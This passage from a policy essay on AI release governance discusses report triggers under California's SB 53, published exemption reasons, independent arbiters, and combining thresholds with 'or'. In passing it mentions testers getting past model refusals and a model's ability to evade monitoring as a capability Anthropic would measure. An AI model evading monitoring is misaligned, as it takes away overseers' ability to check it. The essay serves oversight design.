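One way to use public availability as a trigger without excessive paperwork is to require a short report for every public release and a fuller one above a threshold. The short report could be a page long and would identify the earlier model that the new one builds on, list the tests the company ran and those it skipped, disclose whether any score passed a warning level, and describe changes to the safeguards. In California's version, smaller frontier developers publish basic facts and large ones add their risk assessments. OpenAI's recent addenda are also close to this approach.

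The main drawback is the amount of work, because companies release models so often. Campsie and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released five models between them in one week in September 2026. A standard form would reduce the work, and an exemption based on revenue, like California's, would spare small developers.

Fuller reports carry a different risk, because an account of exactly how testers got past a model's refusals could help an attacker do the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, describes a trade-off between openness, which lets others hold a company to account, and secrecy, which keeps information from people who would misuse it. This risk can justify leaving out some details, but rarely the result itself.

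A second proposal is that whenever a company decides a release is exempt, it should publish its reason by the day of release, including the clause it relied on, the model it used for comparison, and the person or committee that decided. OpenAI could have done this for GPT-4.1 in a paragraph. Google would have had to state on February 12 which model its Deep Think mode was running on, and a misleading answer might have been illegal under SB 53.

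This is probably the least burdensome of the proposals, but it still has drawbacks for companies. OpenAI's best comparison for GPT-4.1 was o3, which it hadn't released, so a candid explanation might have revealed a product two days early. An exemption based on training compute would require a company to disclose a figure that most companies keep secret. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure would put the company at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue was too important for it to stay silent.

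Outsiders could also decide the doubtful cases. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model ships. She compares this with accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it, so that companies don't write the rules for their own audits. She also cites Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal that the government set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the methods.

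Gallagher warns that an audit is of little use if the rules require little of the company. Anthropic's framework for SB 53, for example, defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that the company had complied.

Outside assessors' access to evidence is another difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually open arrangement, in which METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Even so, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different assessor might have reached a different view. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace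 of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organizations, with access similar to that of its own risk staff.

An outsider should be able to settle coverage disputes more easily than questions about overall risk. An arbiter would have needed a few internal records and perhaps an afternoon to decide whether Deep Think was running on a new model. The dispute over autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex would have taken longer, but the arbiter could have ruled that inconclusive tests meant the safeguard applied. The drawbacks of arbitration are delay, fees and the risk of leaks. An arbiter that companies pay may also hesitate to rule against them, a concern the Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised about existing outside testers.

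The last proposal is to join several triggers with "or," so that a release is exempt only if it escapes all of them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) does this for published safety claims. Its standards would apply to a claim if the model is above a compute threshold, or if the model is intended for wide use and the claim concerns its dangerous abilities or the justification for releasing it. The second condition is meant to catch small but dangerous models below the threshold. It would need changes to work as a trigger for reports, because a company could escape it by making no claims.

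Triggers joined by "or" miss fewer dangerous releases than triggers joined by "and". Suppose each of three triggers misses 30 percent of dangerous releases, independently of the others. If meeting any one trigger is enough, the rule fails only when all three miss, which is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of the time. If a model has to meet all three, the rule fails whenever any one misses, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 65.7 percent of the time. OpenAI added a further required condition in its reading of its cybersecurity safeguard, and Google did the same in its retest rule of April 2026.

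Joining the triggers with "or" also covers more harmless models. If each of three triggers independently covers 20 percent of them, the combined rule covers 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 48.8 percent. That is tolerable if the duty is to write a page, but very expensive if it is to halt a launch. The benefit would also be smaller in practice, because the same model can escape several triggers at once. For example, a distilled model may use little compute and also score too low on a cheap test to set off a warning.

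Kaplan also argues for a combination of measures. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic wants to consider a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. These measures follow risk more closely than compute does. But all three require access to the company's systems, so they would be of little use to the public without outside evaluators.

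### The case for discretion

Companies and some independent commentators have good arguments against strict definitions, which age quickly. The GPT-4 of 2023 is now a very low standard for a frontier model, and California's compute threshold was missing capable models within a year of taking effect. A lower threshold might soon cover startups whose models nobody fears, the objection David Sacks raised to Anthropic's draft bill. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so it may be a strength of SB 53 that it doesn't define them. Gallagher agrees that officials shouldn't write the technical details but doesn't think the companies should either.

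Many variants also add little risk, as GPT-4.1 suggests, so someone has to decide which changes matter. The company's own researchers usually know the model best.

Strict wording can also lead companies to promise less. xAI eventually replaced its numerical limit with an overall judgment, and SB 53's penalties give other companies a reason to avoid numbers too. A minimum standard in law would limit how much they could weaken their pledges.

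Karnofsky's remark suggests that a strict threshold can also lead people to measure less honestly, because everyone involved has a reason to doubt a test result that would force the company to stop a launch. This problem is much smaller when the threshold requires a report rather than a pause, because a report is a small burden and staff have less reason to argue their way out of writing one. Discretion therefore seems most defensible in the choice of tests and safeguards, and least defensible in the decision to publish nothing.
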